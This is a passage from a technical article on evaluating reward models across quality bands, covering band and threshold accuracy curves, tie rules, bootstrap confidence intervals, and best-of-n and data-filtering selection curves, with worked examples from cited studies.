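Samples from an already optimised model test whether the reward model can guide further training. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages: 44,000 of responses from their initial model, 52,000 of responses selected by best-of-n sampling (usually n = 16), and 22,000 of responses from models trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly. Their final preference model gave higher scores to the responses from each successive stage. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 74 percent in the first stage to 70 percent in the second and 67 percent in the third, which they attribute to the difficulty of distinguishing between better responses. Accuracy on the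 initial model's responses would have overestimated accuracy on the optimised models' responses by seven points.

Optimised models also tend to give less varied responses, which leaves fewer distinct comparisons to test. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by collecting data from several versions of the model at once, and an evaluator can do the same. The evaluator should also avoid relying only on responses sampled before training, because once a trained model's responses beat everything in that sample, they all have a quantile of 1 and the curve can no longer distinguish between them.

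The choice of population can change which response ranks higher, as well as where each response stands. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, measure a response by the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from a chosen language model. In one of their examples, there are three equally common types of people, and a random person prefers response 2 to response 1, response 3 to response 2, and response 1 to response 3, each with a probability of two thirds. Response 2 ranks highest if the language model mostly produces response 1, but response 3 ranks highest if it mostly produces response 2. No single quality score can represent such preferences, so the evaluator has to choose a population before ranking the responses.

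The reward model's scores also generally depend on which language model produced the responses in its training pairs. Munos and colleagues show that this holds even with unlimited data. An evaluation should therefore state the source of both the training pairs and the test responses.

### Separate bands or a rising threshold

A band accuracy curve uses separate bands, such as 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. A rising threshold instead includes every pair in which both responses lie above 0.6, then those in which both lie above 0.8, and so on. A threshold of zero includes all pairs, so the curve starts at ordinary pairwise accuracy.

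The table compares the two methods for the earlier imaginary reward model that guesses only within the top fifth and for one that guesses only within the middle fifth.

| Lower limit | Top fifth: band (%) | Top fifth: threshold (%) | Middle fifth: band (%) | Middle fifth: threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 96.9 | 100 | 96.9 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 94.4 | 50 | 94.4 |
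| 0.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |

The bands show exactly where each model fails. The threshold curve for the model that guesses in the top fifth declines gradually, which could suggest that its judgement gets steadily worse as quality rises. The other model's curve barely shows its failure, because most pairs above 0.4 contain responses from different bands, and the model orders all of those correctly.

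Points on a threshold curve are also correlated, since every pair above 0.9 is also above 0.8. If the pairs are independent and their outcomes vary equally, the correlation between the accuracy estimates at thresholds $u_1$ and $u_2$, with $u_2$ the higher, is

$$\frac{1 - u_2}{1 - u_1}$$

It is 0.5 for thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. A few unlucky pairs near the top can therefore lower several neighbouring points and create an apparent trend. Five low points in a row are much weaker evidence than five low results from separate measurements. Selection curves have the same weakness if every point comes from one pool of responses, because the top 10 percent is part of the top 30 percent.

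Rising thresholds still have the advantage that each point except the last uses more pairs than the corresponding band. They also suit a developer who intends to keep everything above a cut-off. Separate bands are better for finding where a reward model fails. Their estimates are independent when no two pairs share a response or a prompt, but narrow bands may contain too few pairs to be useful.

### Quantiles of other quantities

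Some studies group pairs by how much their two members differ in score. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025), which tests reward models for speech quality, sorts pairs of recordings by the gap between their average listener ratings and splits them into equal-sized bins. All the models erred most often on the pairs with the smallest gaps, where even the best had error rates of 40 percent or more. Landesberg found a similar pattern when GPT-5 compared two text responses directly, with accuracy rising from 66.3 percent for small gaps in reference score to 94.1 percent for large ones. These bins don't measure how good the items are, so a pair of superb recordings and a pair of terrible ones fall in the same bin if their gaps are equal.

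The gap can also be the difference between the reward model's own scores for two responses. Bai and colleagues used this gap to check whether preference models were right as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very well, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were right slightly more often than predicted. This tests how well score differences express confidence, and a model could pass it overall while performing badly among the best responses.

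The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations takes quantiles across task categories, so it ranks subjects instead of responses. A reward model with low accuracy at the bottom quantile of categories is weak in some subjects, but its errors there could be among the best responses, the worst ones or both.

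## Estimating accuracy within quality bands

In 2022, Bai and colleagues plotted an early rising-threshold curve from comparisons they had already collected. Accuracy fell as the score threshold rose. They gave three possible reasons, one of which was that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. They also expected diminishing returns from further training once a language model's responses score highly enough.

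Each model's own scores determine which pairs it is tested on, so two models at the same threshold may be tested on different pairs. The curve also leaves out any excellent response that the model scored too low.

Bai and colleagues' calibration plot groups pairs by the difference between the two scores, not by how high the scores are, so it can miss a failure among the best responses. Suppose that 90 percent of the pairs with a score difference of 1 are ordinary pairs, which the model orders with 75 percent accuracy, and the other 10 percent are pairs of excellent responses, which it orders with 55 percent accuracy. The average accuracy is 73 percent, which matches the Bradley-Terry formula's prediction.

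*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, reduces such a plot to one number, the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|P(B_m) - p(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the n comparisons fall into M bins by the predicted probability that a given response wins. For each bin, p is the average prediction and P is the share of actual wins. Every pair appears twice, once in each order, so the result doesn't depend on which response comes first. Computing this error separately for each quality band would expose the failure in the example above.

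Few evaluations yet break accuracy down by response quality. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) splits the accuracy of language model judges by eight conditions, none of which is response quality. The conditions include factual errors, omissions, style, length and response order.

### From sampled responses to a band's accuracy

To measure accuracy by reference quality, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

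1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the language model of interest.
2. Collect a reference rating for every response.
3. Rank the responses to each prompt by these ratings and divide the ranking into bands.
4. Pair the responses within each band, and use a separate set of reference labels to decide which response in each pair is better.
5. Score the responses with the reward model and calculate the share of pairs that it orders correctly, with a fixed rule for ties.
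6. Calculate an interval around each band's accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator samples 20 responses to each of 500 prompts and divides each prompt's ranking into five equal bands. Each band then contains four responses per prompt, which form six pairs, so there are 3,000 pairs per band across all prompts. The number of pairs per band falls quickly as the bands get narrower.

| Band | Responses per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs | Standard error at 65% accuracy (points) |
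|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4 | 6 | 3,000 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| One tenth | 2 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 |
| One twentieth | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

The standard error for the top tenth is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 61 to 69 percent. For a band one fifth wide, the standard error is 0.9 points if all 3,000 pairs are independent and 2.1 points if the model gets each prompt's six pairs either all right or all wrong. The top twentieth has no pairs, even though the evaluator has collected 10,000 responses.

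With within-prompt ranks, every prompt contributes the same number of pairs. With pooled ranks, a prompt with all 20 responses in the top band contributes 190 pairs, while one with four contributes six, so a few prompts can dominate the result. The evaluator can prevent this by calculating accuracy for each prompt and then averaging across prompts. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (Deviyani and Diaz, 2025) does this for automatic measures of translation quality.

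If the evaluator can't label every pair, a random sample from each band will give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but a sample of the most contentious pairs will not. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao et al., 2026) compared ten reward models on responses to 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairings of models, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in the ten comparisons on which the two models' preferences differed most. The top model agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of its comparisons, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on the RewardBench 2 list, came last at 24.9 percent. These figures are useful for ranking the models, but they don't estimate accuracy on ordinary pairs. The ten agreement rates average 50 percent, as one would expect when usually only one of the two models is right in each comparison.

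### Separate labels for bands and pairs

Reference ratings contain errors, so using the same ratings to form bands and to judge pairs distorts the accuracy estimate. Two responses in a narrow band have nearly equal ratings by construction. The small difference between their ratings is a poor guide to which response is better, even if their true quality differs considerably.

The constant-noise model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose each human rating also contains an independent error with the same variance as the reward model's, and the evaluator selects responses within a very narrow range of ratings. Measured against those ratings, the reward model orders about 50 percent of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. On the same responses, it would get 61 percent against a second, equally noisy set of ratings and 70 percent against true quality.

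With two ratings per response, the evaluator can use one set to form the bands and the other to decide which response in each pair is better, then swap the sets and average the results. In the example, this requires 20,000 ratings. Collecting the second 10,000 costs less than having raters compare every pair directly, which would take 15,000 comparisons across the five bands. Direct comparisons may still be better when raters tend to give most good responses the same rating.

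A second set of labels helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. If both annotators overrate long answers, too many long answers will end up in the top band, and they will also win comparisons there. Running the same language model judge twice has a similar weakness, because the second run averages out some of the random variation but doesn't remove biases shared by both runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale.

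### Ties in the scores and in the reference

The way ties are scored can change a band's accuracy more than the choice of reward model. Suppose a model gives equal scores to 30 percent of the pairs in the top band and orders 70 percent of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 70 percent if the evaluator drops the ties, 64 percent if each tie gets half credit, and 49 percent if ties count as errors. Razin and colleagues give half credit, while *RewardUQ* counts ties as errors.

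Conventional reward models seldom produce ties because their scores have many decimal places, but judges that rate responses on a short scale often do. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured strict agreement, which required a judge to rate the response GPT-4 preferred higher than the other one. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B reached 50.1 percent and InternLM2.5 20B reached 16.9 percent. Ties count against a judge under this measure, so the low figure for InternLM2.5 doesn't mean that it usually preferred the worse response.

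Ties are often most common among the best responses. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) found that a model trained to rate images from an older dataset gave the maximum score to most images from newer, better generators. Such a model's accuracy in the top band would depend almost entirely on the tie rule. Evaluators should therefore report the share of ties in each band alongside the accuracy.

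The reference labels can also contain ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and marked 39 as equally good. An automatic judge agreed with them on 41 of the remaining 57, or 72 percent. Excluding ties is reasonable, but the result then applies only to pairs where people can see a difference.

Including reference ties would also limit the accuracy some models can reach. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that accuracy is a weighted sum of discriminative ability and specificity when a reference tie counts as correct only if the reward model gives both responses exactly the same score. Under that rule, a model that never gives two responses identical scores would get all 39 ties wrong, and its accuracy on the 96 pairs could not exceed 59 percent. Excluding reference ties and giving half credit for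 score ties avoids this limit and keeps the expected accuracy of guessing at 50 percent in every band.

Excluding ties also reduces precision. If annotators marked the same share of top-tenth pairs as ties in the 500-prompt example, only about 300 of the 500 pairs would remain, and the standard error would rise from 2.1 to 2.8 points.

### Intervals for a band

The simple formula for the standard error treats pairs as independent, but the six pairs from a prompt's top fifth involve only four responses. If the reward model badly overrates one response, it can misrank several pairs at once. For a model that orders the four responses at random, this overlap alone makes the variance 44 percent higher than the formula gives.

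Prompts also differ in difficulty. If a model's accuracy is 80 percent on half of the prompts and 50 percent on the others, the standard error for a fifth rises from 0.9 to 1.1 points, even without the effect of shared responses.

The bootstrap includes both effects in the interval without modeling them. The evaluator randomly draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, keeping all of each prompt's responses, scores and labels, and recalculates the accuracy in every band. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results for each band form its interval. Resampling individual pairs instead would ignore the dependence between pairs from the same prompt and usually make the interval too narrow.

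With pooled ranks, the evaluator must also recalculate the bands in each round, because the cut-off for the top tenth depends on which prompts are in the sample. Keeping the original cut-off would leave that uncertainty out of the interval. Recalculating makes no difference with within-prompt ranks, because each prompt's ranking stays the same.

Comparisons are also not fully independent when the same person rates several pairs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, annotators agreed with the judge 72 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 59 to 82 percent. A standard formula for 57 independent comparisons gives the same limits. But each annotator judged 12 pairs, so the real uncertainty may be greater if some annotators agree with the judge more than others.

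A 95 percent confidence interval calculated separately for each band is a pointwise interval. It suits an evaluator who decided in advance to examine one band. Each interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true accuracy, so with ten independent bands, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 40 percent. Anyone who scans the whole curve for its lowest point needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95 percent chance of all containing the true accuracies.

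The same bootstrap can provide them. In each round, the evaluator divides every band's deviation from its original estimate by that band's standard error and records the largest result, ignoring the sign:

$$T = \max_b \frac{|A_b^{*} - A_b|}{s_b}$$

Here $A_b$ is the original accuracy in band b, $A_b^{*}$ is the accuracy in the resampled data, and $s_b$ is the standard error. The 95th percentile of T replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. For ten independent bands, this percentile is about 2.8, so the interval for the top tenth in the example widens from 65 ± 4 to 65 ± 6 percentage points. The multiplier is smaller for a threshold curve because neighbouring points on it are correlated.

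To compare two bands or two reward models, the evaluator should calculate the difference within each round, because both figures come from the same prompts. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65 and 68 percent in the top tenth and disagree on a quarter of its pairs. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, which is too large to establish which model is better. A 3-point difference would need about 1,060 prompts to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

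Comparing many models on many bands further increases the risk of false discoveries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) handles a similar problem in comparing three more expensive judges with cheaper versions of the same models on nine datasets. It treats the 27 comparisons as one family and applies the Holm correction, which tests the strongest result at 0.05/27, the next at 0.05/26, and so on until a result fails. Six comparisons showed a clear difference, ten showed practical equality, one met both criteria, and ten were inconclusive. A study of several reward models in ten bands each would easily reach 27 comparisons, and some of its bands would be small.

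### More samples from the same model

With 40 responses per prompt, the top twentieth contains two responses, or one pair, so the 500 prompts provide 500 pairs. With 100 responses per prompt, it contains five responses, or ten pairs, for a total of 5,000. But these pairs still come from only 500 prompts. If accuracy is 80 percent on half of the prompts and 50 percent on the others, sampling more responses per prompt can't reduce the standard error below 0.7 points, and the evaluator would need new prompts to reduce it further.

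More responses also make the bands themselves more accurate. The second-best of 20 responses belongs to the top tenth of the sample, but there is a 39 percent chance that its true quantile is below 0.9. A curve based on 20 responses therefore blurs the boundary between the top tenth and the band below it.

Larger samples can also contain rare responses that smaller ones miss. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) tracked five questions as the number of sampled answers grew. New wrong answers became harder for the reward model to identify as wrong, and in some cases one of them replaced a correct answer as the highest-scoring response. When the evaluator ranks responses by the reward model's score, accuracy in the top band may therefore look better with 20 responses per prompt than with 1,000.

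The main drawback is the cost of human ratings, since sampling 100 responses to each of 500 prompts produces 50,000 responses to rate. A cheaper judge could select promising responses for human raters, but the top band would then lack any excellent response that the judge missed. The reward model under test should never make this selection, because its test would then exclude the excellent responses it underrates.

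### Responses from a stronger model

A stronger language model produces excellent responses without a search through thousands of samples. *Chasing the Tail* used this approach to test rubric-based rewards, in which a language model checks each response against a list of weighted criteria. Pairs for the low-reward region came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model the researchers planned to train, and pairs for the high-reward region came from Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. The researchers used 1,000 random training prompts, decided each rubric preference by a majority of five gradings, and counted ties as errors.

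The two regions barely overlap. In a separate test, the judge preferred the base model's response to Qwen3-8B's only about 5 percent of the time. If those preferences reflect a single ranking, Qwen3-8B's responses have an average quantile of about 0.95 among the base model's responses.

| Rubric | High-reward accuracy (%) | Low-reward accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 |
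| Refined with one pair of good responses | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great responses | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Refining the rubric with four pairs of great responses raised accuracy by 9 points in the high-reward region but only by 3 in the low-reward region. The high-reward figures are hard to interpret because ties count as errors. If the original rubric tied on a fifth of the pairs and ranked the rest at random, its accuracy would be 40 percent, almost exactly the reported figure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties, which is a real improvement when the right response wins but is different from correcting reversed preferences. In one medical example, two great responses had the same score until the refined rubric added a criterion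 about urgent imaging that only one of them met.

The 1.3-point difference between the last two rubrics in the high-reward region is too small to interpret. With one pair per prompt, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Because both responses in each pair came from the same model, the rubric couldn't succeed just by recognising the stronger model's style. But Qwen3-8B's typical responses may still differ from the base model's best ones in length, format or reasoning, even when their quality is similar. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy can be misleading when the test responses differ substantially from those of the model being trained. An evaluator can check for this by measuring accuracy on each model's responses in a band where their quality overlaps.

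### Pairs from neighbouring bands

Pairing each response in the top fifth with each response in the next fifth gives 16 pairs per prompt, or 8,000 in the 500-prompt example. These pairs are easier because their responses differ by 0.2 in quantile on average, compared with 0.067 for two random responses from the same fifth. Accuracy on such pairs should therefore never appear on the same curve as accuracy within bands. For the top twentieth, pairing across bands adds no information in the example, because comparing the best response with the second-best uses the same 500 pairs as the top tenth.

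Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, tested reward models on pairs of images from neighbouring quality levels. The low and medium images came from an existing collection of human comparisons, in which people had preferred the medium image. To make the high-quality image, they had a language model write a more detailed version of the prompt and gave it to a state-of-the-art image generator. The table shows how often selected reward models scored the better image higher.

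| Model | Medium over low (%) | High over medium (%) | High over low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |

The accuracy of CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, falls close to chance when the choice is between medium-quality and high-quality images. Ba and colleagues think this is because CLIP gives higher scores to simple images that contain only what the prompt mentions. HPSv2 and PickScore show no such drop, so accuracy doesn't always fall when image quality is high.

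Ba and colleagues trained ICT-HP, their own model, on images made in the same way, always treating the image from the detailed prompt as the best. It could therefore have reached its 100 percent accuracy by recognising how an image was made. On the only comparison that people had labelled, medium against low, it was 8 points less accurate than PickScore. Its lead of almost 10 points in average accuracy comes entirely from the two comparisons that use the new images.

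### Deliberately damaged copies

An evaluator can also create pairs by damaging responses, for example by deleting a word. Each original then has a worse copy, so every band has plenty of pairs and human raters don't need to compare them. Deviyani and Diaz made four damaged copies of each translation and measured how often automatic metrics scored the original higher. They grouped the English-to-German translations by existing expert quality scores. Accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost linearly with quality. Translations from English to Russian and from Chinese to English showed similar trends.

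This is the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found, but the two studies used very different pairs. Deviyani and Diaz note that their changes badly damage good translations, while poor ones are hard to make noticeably worse. A good system would also be unlikely to leave out a random word, so the test contains few of the subtle differences found between real translations. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) compared actual translations of the same source text and found that metrics struggled especially with those that had only minor errors or none. A reward model could likewise have high accuracy on damaged copies of excellent responses but low accuracy on pairs of different excellent responses. Only the second result is relevant to choosing among a strong language model's responses.

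### Smoothing across bands

Smoothing uses pairs from nearby quality levels to stabilise each point on the curve. The evaluator selects pairs of responses with similar quantiles, places each pair at the midpoint of its two quantiles and averages accuracy within a moving window. Without the limit on quantile difference, a pair containing the best and worst responses to a prompt would be counted as middling quality, because its midpoint is near 0.5.

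In the 500-prompt example, averaging the top tenth with the tenth below it doubles the number of pairs to 1,000 and reduces the standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 percentage points. However, averaging also hides sudden changes in accuracy. If a reward model is perfect up to the 0.9 quantile and performs at chance (50 percent) above it, the smoothed estimate for the top tenth is 75 percent.

The problem is worst at the ends of the curve, where the window can extend in only one direction. Fitting a sloping line within each window reduces the error when accuracy changes gradually, but it can't recover a sudden drop. An evaluator who smooths the curve should therefore state the window's width and also show the unsmoothed bands.

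## Estimating the quality of what a reward model selects

The selection curve directly measures the quality of the responses a reward model selects, which band accuracy does not. Estimating the curve requires only a score and a reference rating for each response, so the evaluator doesn't have to build pairs.

### From score quantiles to selection curves

A reward model's scores rank the responses to a prompt. Let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average reference quality of the responses at position u. If quality is also expressed as a quantile, a perfect reward model has g(u) = u. If the scores are unrelated to quality, g is flat.

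Jacobson and colleagues note that a random response's within-prompt score quantile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that scores don't tie. The chance that all n responses fall below u is therefore uⁿ, and the highest of them, which best-of-n selects, has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The average quality of the selected response is

$$B(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

A developer who keeps the top fraction q of responses gets the plain average of g above the cut:

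$$T(q) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} g(u)\, du$$

For best-of-n, g comes from within-prompt ranks, averaged over prompts. For a filter that pools prompts, it comes from the pooled ranking.

For the earlier imaginary reward model that ranks the worst 2 percent of responses above all the others, g rises steadily to 1 at u = 0.98, then drops almost to zero.

| Samples (n) | Best-of-n quality | Perfect model | Fraction kept (%) | Quality of kept responses | Perfect model |
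|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both curves rise and then fall, but the turning point doesn't show where the bad responses are. The top-fraction curve starts to fall once the developer keeps less than 20 percent, although the misranked responses occupy only the top 2 percent. Tightening the cut raises the average only if the responses it removes are worse than the average of those that remain. At 20 percent, the responses at the cutoff and those above it both average 0.82. Any tighter cut removes good responses, so the bad ones make up a growing share of the rest. To locate the misranked responses, the evaluator has to plot g itself.

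Best-of-n selection and data filtering also weight the highest-scoring responses differently. The average score quantile is 0.9 for both best-of-9 and the top fifth, but best-of-9 picks one of the misranked responses 17 percent of the time, while they make up 10 percent of the top fifth. The selected quality is 0.75 for best-of-9 and 0.82 for the top fifth. A curve measured for a data filter therefore can't replace a best-of-n curve, even at the same average score quantile.

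In the constant-noise model, by contrast, both curves keep rising. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the gain from selection is 71 percent of a perfect model's gain at every n. With 16 samples, for example, the selected response averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for perfect selection.

Methods that adjust n to the prompt also depend on whether g is still rising. Jacobson and colleagues decide whether to draw a second batch of responses by weighing the expected rise in score quantile against the extra computing and waiting time. A higher score quantile helps only where g rises. With the faulty model in the table, moving from the 0.97 quantile to the 0.99 quantile would replace an excellent response with a terrible one.

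### An exact estimate from a fixed sample

Suppose an evaluator has M responses to a prompt, each with a score and a reference rating. The simplest way to estimate best-of-n quality is to draw n of them at random, note the rating of the highest-scoring one, and repeat many times. A short formula gives the result that this simulation would approach. There are C(M, n) ways to choose n responses from M. The response of rank k, counting from the lowest score, wins whenever the subset includes it and takes its other n − 1 members from the k − 1 responses below it. With y_k for the reference quality of that response, the estimate is

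$$\hat{B}(n) = \sum_{k=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, y_k$$

This estimate of the true average is unbiased for any n up to M. For example, four responses ranked from lowest score to highest might be wrong, right, right and wrong, with a right answer counted as 1.

| n | Weight of rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Estimate | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
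| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The highest-scoring response is wrong, so more sampling makes the outcome worse even though a right answer is almost always available.

The subsets must not contain the same response twice. An evaluator who draws with replacement will often miss the top response and so underestimate the effect of selection. In the example, drawing four times with replacement gives an estimate of 0.31 instead of 0.

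When several responses have the same score, the evaluator can give each one the average quality of the tied group, which is the expected result of breaking ties at random. If the two highest-scoring responses in the example tied, each would count as 0.5, and the estimate for n = 4 would be 0.5.

The highest-scoring response always has a weight of n/M. With 32 samples, that response has half the weight in the estimate for n = 16 and all of it for n = 32. Precision at the right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on the number of prompts. With 500 prompts and half of the selected answers correct, the standard error at n = M is 2.2 percentage points. Resampling whole prompts gives a confidence interval, as it does for bands.

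Large values of n are practical because few of the responses need ratings. To estimate best-of-1,000, an evaluator could score 10,000 responses to each prompt and collect ratings for only the 50 highest-scoring ones, which carry more than 99 percent of the weight. The evaluator could even draw one response per prompt using the probabilities in the formula and rate only that one, which would keep the estimate unbiased but add random error.

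### Best-of-K curves as a benchmark

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built such curves into the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used five existing tests whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts from each test, 32 times per prompt. The researchers removed prompts that a model had always answered correctly or always incorrectly, because selection can't change the outcome on those. With some exceptions, they also removed prompts with fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent correct answers. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

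For each reward model, the curve shows the average correctness of the selected response as the number of samples, K, increases from 1 to 32. Because of the filtering, the curve measures how well the reward model chooses when both correct and incorrect responses are available, and its height doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary prompts. Perfect selection always reaches 100 percent at K = 32.

Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers: its maximum over K, its value at K = 32, and the average squared difference between the correctness of the selected response and that of the best one available. Because an answer is either right or wrong, this squared difference is 1 when the reward model selects a wrong answer although a correct one is available, and 0 otherwise. The third number is therefore the average gap between the reward model's curve and that of a perfect reward model.

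For the example with four responses, the highest point is 0.5, the end value is 0 and the average gap is 0.52. The highest point is 0.5 only because the curve starts there. No curve can peak below its value at K = 1, so even a reward model that always picked the worst response would match the language model's unaided accuracy on this measure. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the highest point is largely insensitive to over-optimisation. A peak well above the end value shows that over-optimisation occurred, so the two numbers are most informative together.

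On the coding test, many of the reward models did over-optimise within 32 samples. Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer gives a partial explanation, because it determines the first step of the curve. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are correct and the reward model prefers the correct answer in a share a of such pairs, then

$$B(2) - B(1) = p\,(1-p)\,(2a - 1)$$

InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked only 44 percent of the coding pairs correctly. On a prompt with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, using a model with that accuracy to choose between two samples would lower the success rate from 50 percent to 47 percent. But pairwise accuracy determines the success rate only for two samples. With K = 32 samples, the selected response comes from the top 2 percent of scores about half the time, and those scores contribute little to accuracy on random pairs.

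Frick and colleagues chose 32 samples partly because best-of-32 moves a language model about as far from its starting point as reinforcement learning often does. The formula from the gold-model experiments puts that distance at a KL divergence of 2.5. But pairwise accuracy predicted the results of their training experiment better than the three summary numbers did.

### Selecting from many prompts at once

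Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise for developers who select training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. The evaluator keeps a fixed fraction of the pool and reports the average reference rating of the kept responses, which is T(q) for a pooled ranking. They treat 30 percent as the main setting and vary the fraction from 10 to 70 percent to check whether conclusions depend on it.

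The main test pool has 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent at random gives an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the 30 percent with the highest ratings gives 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, or roughly 40 to 55 percent of the possible gain over random selection. The true share may be higher, because each response has only one rating, which inflates the 3.73.

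Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split each model's shortfall into two parts. They first kept the model's ranking within each prompt but used the ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt, which raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well added only 0.04 to 0.06. Almost all of the loss came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others, which pairwise accuracy on responses to the same prompt can't measure.

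A training experiment confirmed that a reward model can have one of the two abilities without the other. The researchers trained reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. The prediction error for a prompt's four responses splits into the error in their average rating and the errors in how far each response's rating lies from that average. One version of the model learned from both parts of the error, and another learned only from the second. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds.

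| Model size | Training on prompt averages | Pairwise accuracy | Rating of selected set, relative to the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Yes | 0.753 | +0.118 |
| 1.7 billion | No | 0.761 | −0.118 |
| 0.6 billion | Yes | 0.734 | +0.095 |
| 0.6 billion | No | 0.742 | −0.095 |

At both sizes, the version with higher pairwise accuracy selected worse responses from 1,123 new prompts. At the larger size, the 95 percent interval for the difference in rating is 0.072 to 0.160 points, corrected for two comparisons. The result makes sense for HelpSteer, where differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variance in ratings. A model that never learned those differences has little basis for choosing between a mediocre response to one prompt and a good response to another.

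The researchers subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This changed which responses were selected without altering any within-prompt comparison. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it replaced half of the selected responses. The new ones had an average rating of 2.65, while those they replaced had averaged 3.31, so the set's average fell by half of the difference, or 0.33 points. The quality of the selected responses fell for all six reward models at every fraction from 10 to 70 percent, and for five of them it fell the most at 10 percent, the strictest selection.

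Selecting better training data doesn't guarantee a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one language model on data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by the adjusted scores. Each beat the untuned model in only 50 to 51 percent of judged comparisons, and the judges didn't prefer either fine-tuned model over the other.

### Predicting selection beyond the sample

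The exact formula applies only up to n = M, because larger values of n depend on higher score quantiles than the sample reliably contains. For best-of-1,000, half of the weight falls on the top 0.07 percent of scores. A set of 32 responses contains a score that high only about 2 percent of the time, and the evaluator cannot tell when it does. Predicting best-of-1,000 results from 32 responses therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the upper tail.

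*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out what such assumptions imply when every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. With two samples, the outcome depends on which group usually scores higher, and with very many samples it depends on which group has more extremely high scores. Combining these two comparisons gives four phases, which take a simple form when the scores in each group follow a normal distribution.

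| Two samples instead of one | Success with unlimited samples | Typical curve | Correct answers' scores, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Approaches 100% | Rises throughout | Higher mean, wider spread |
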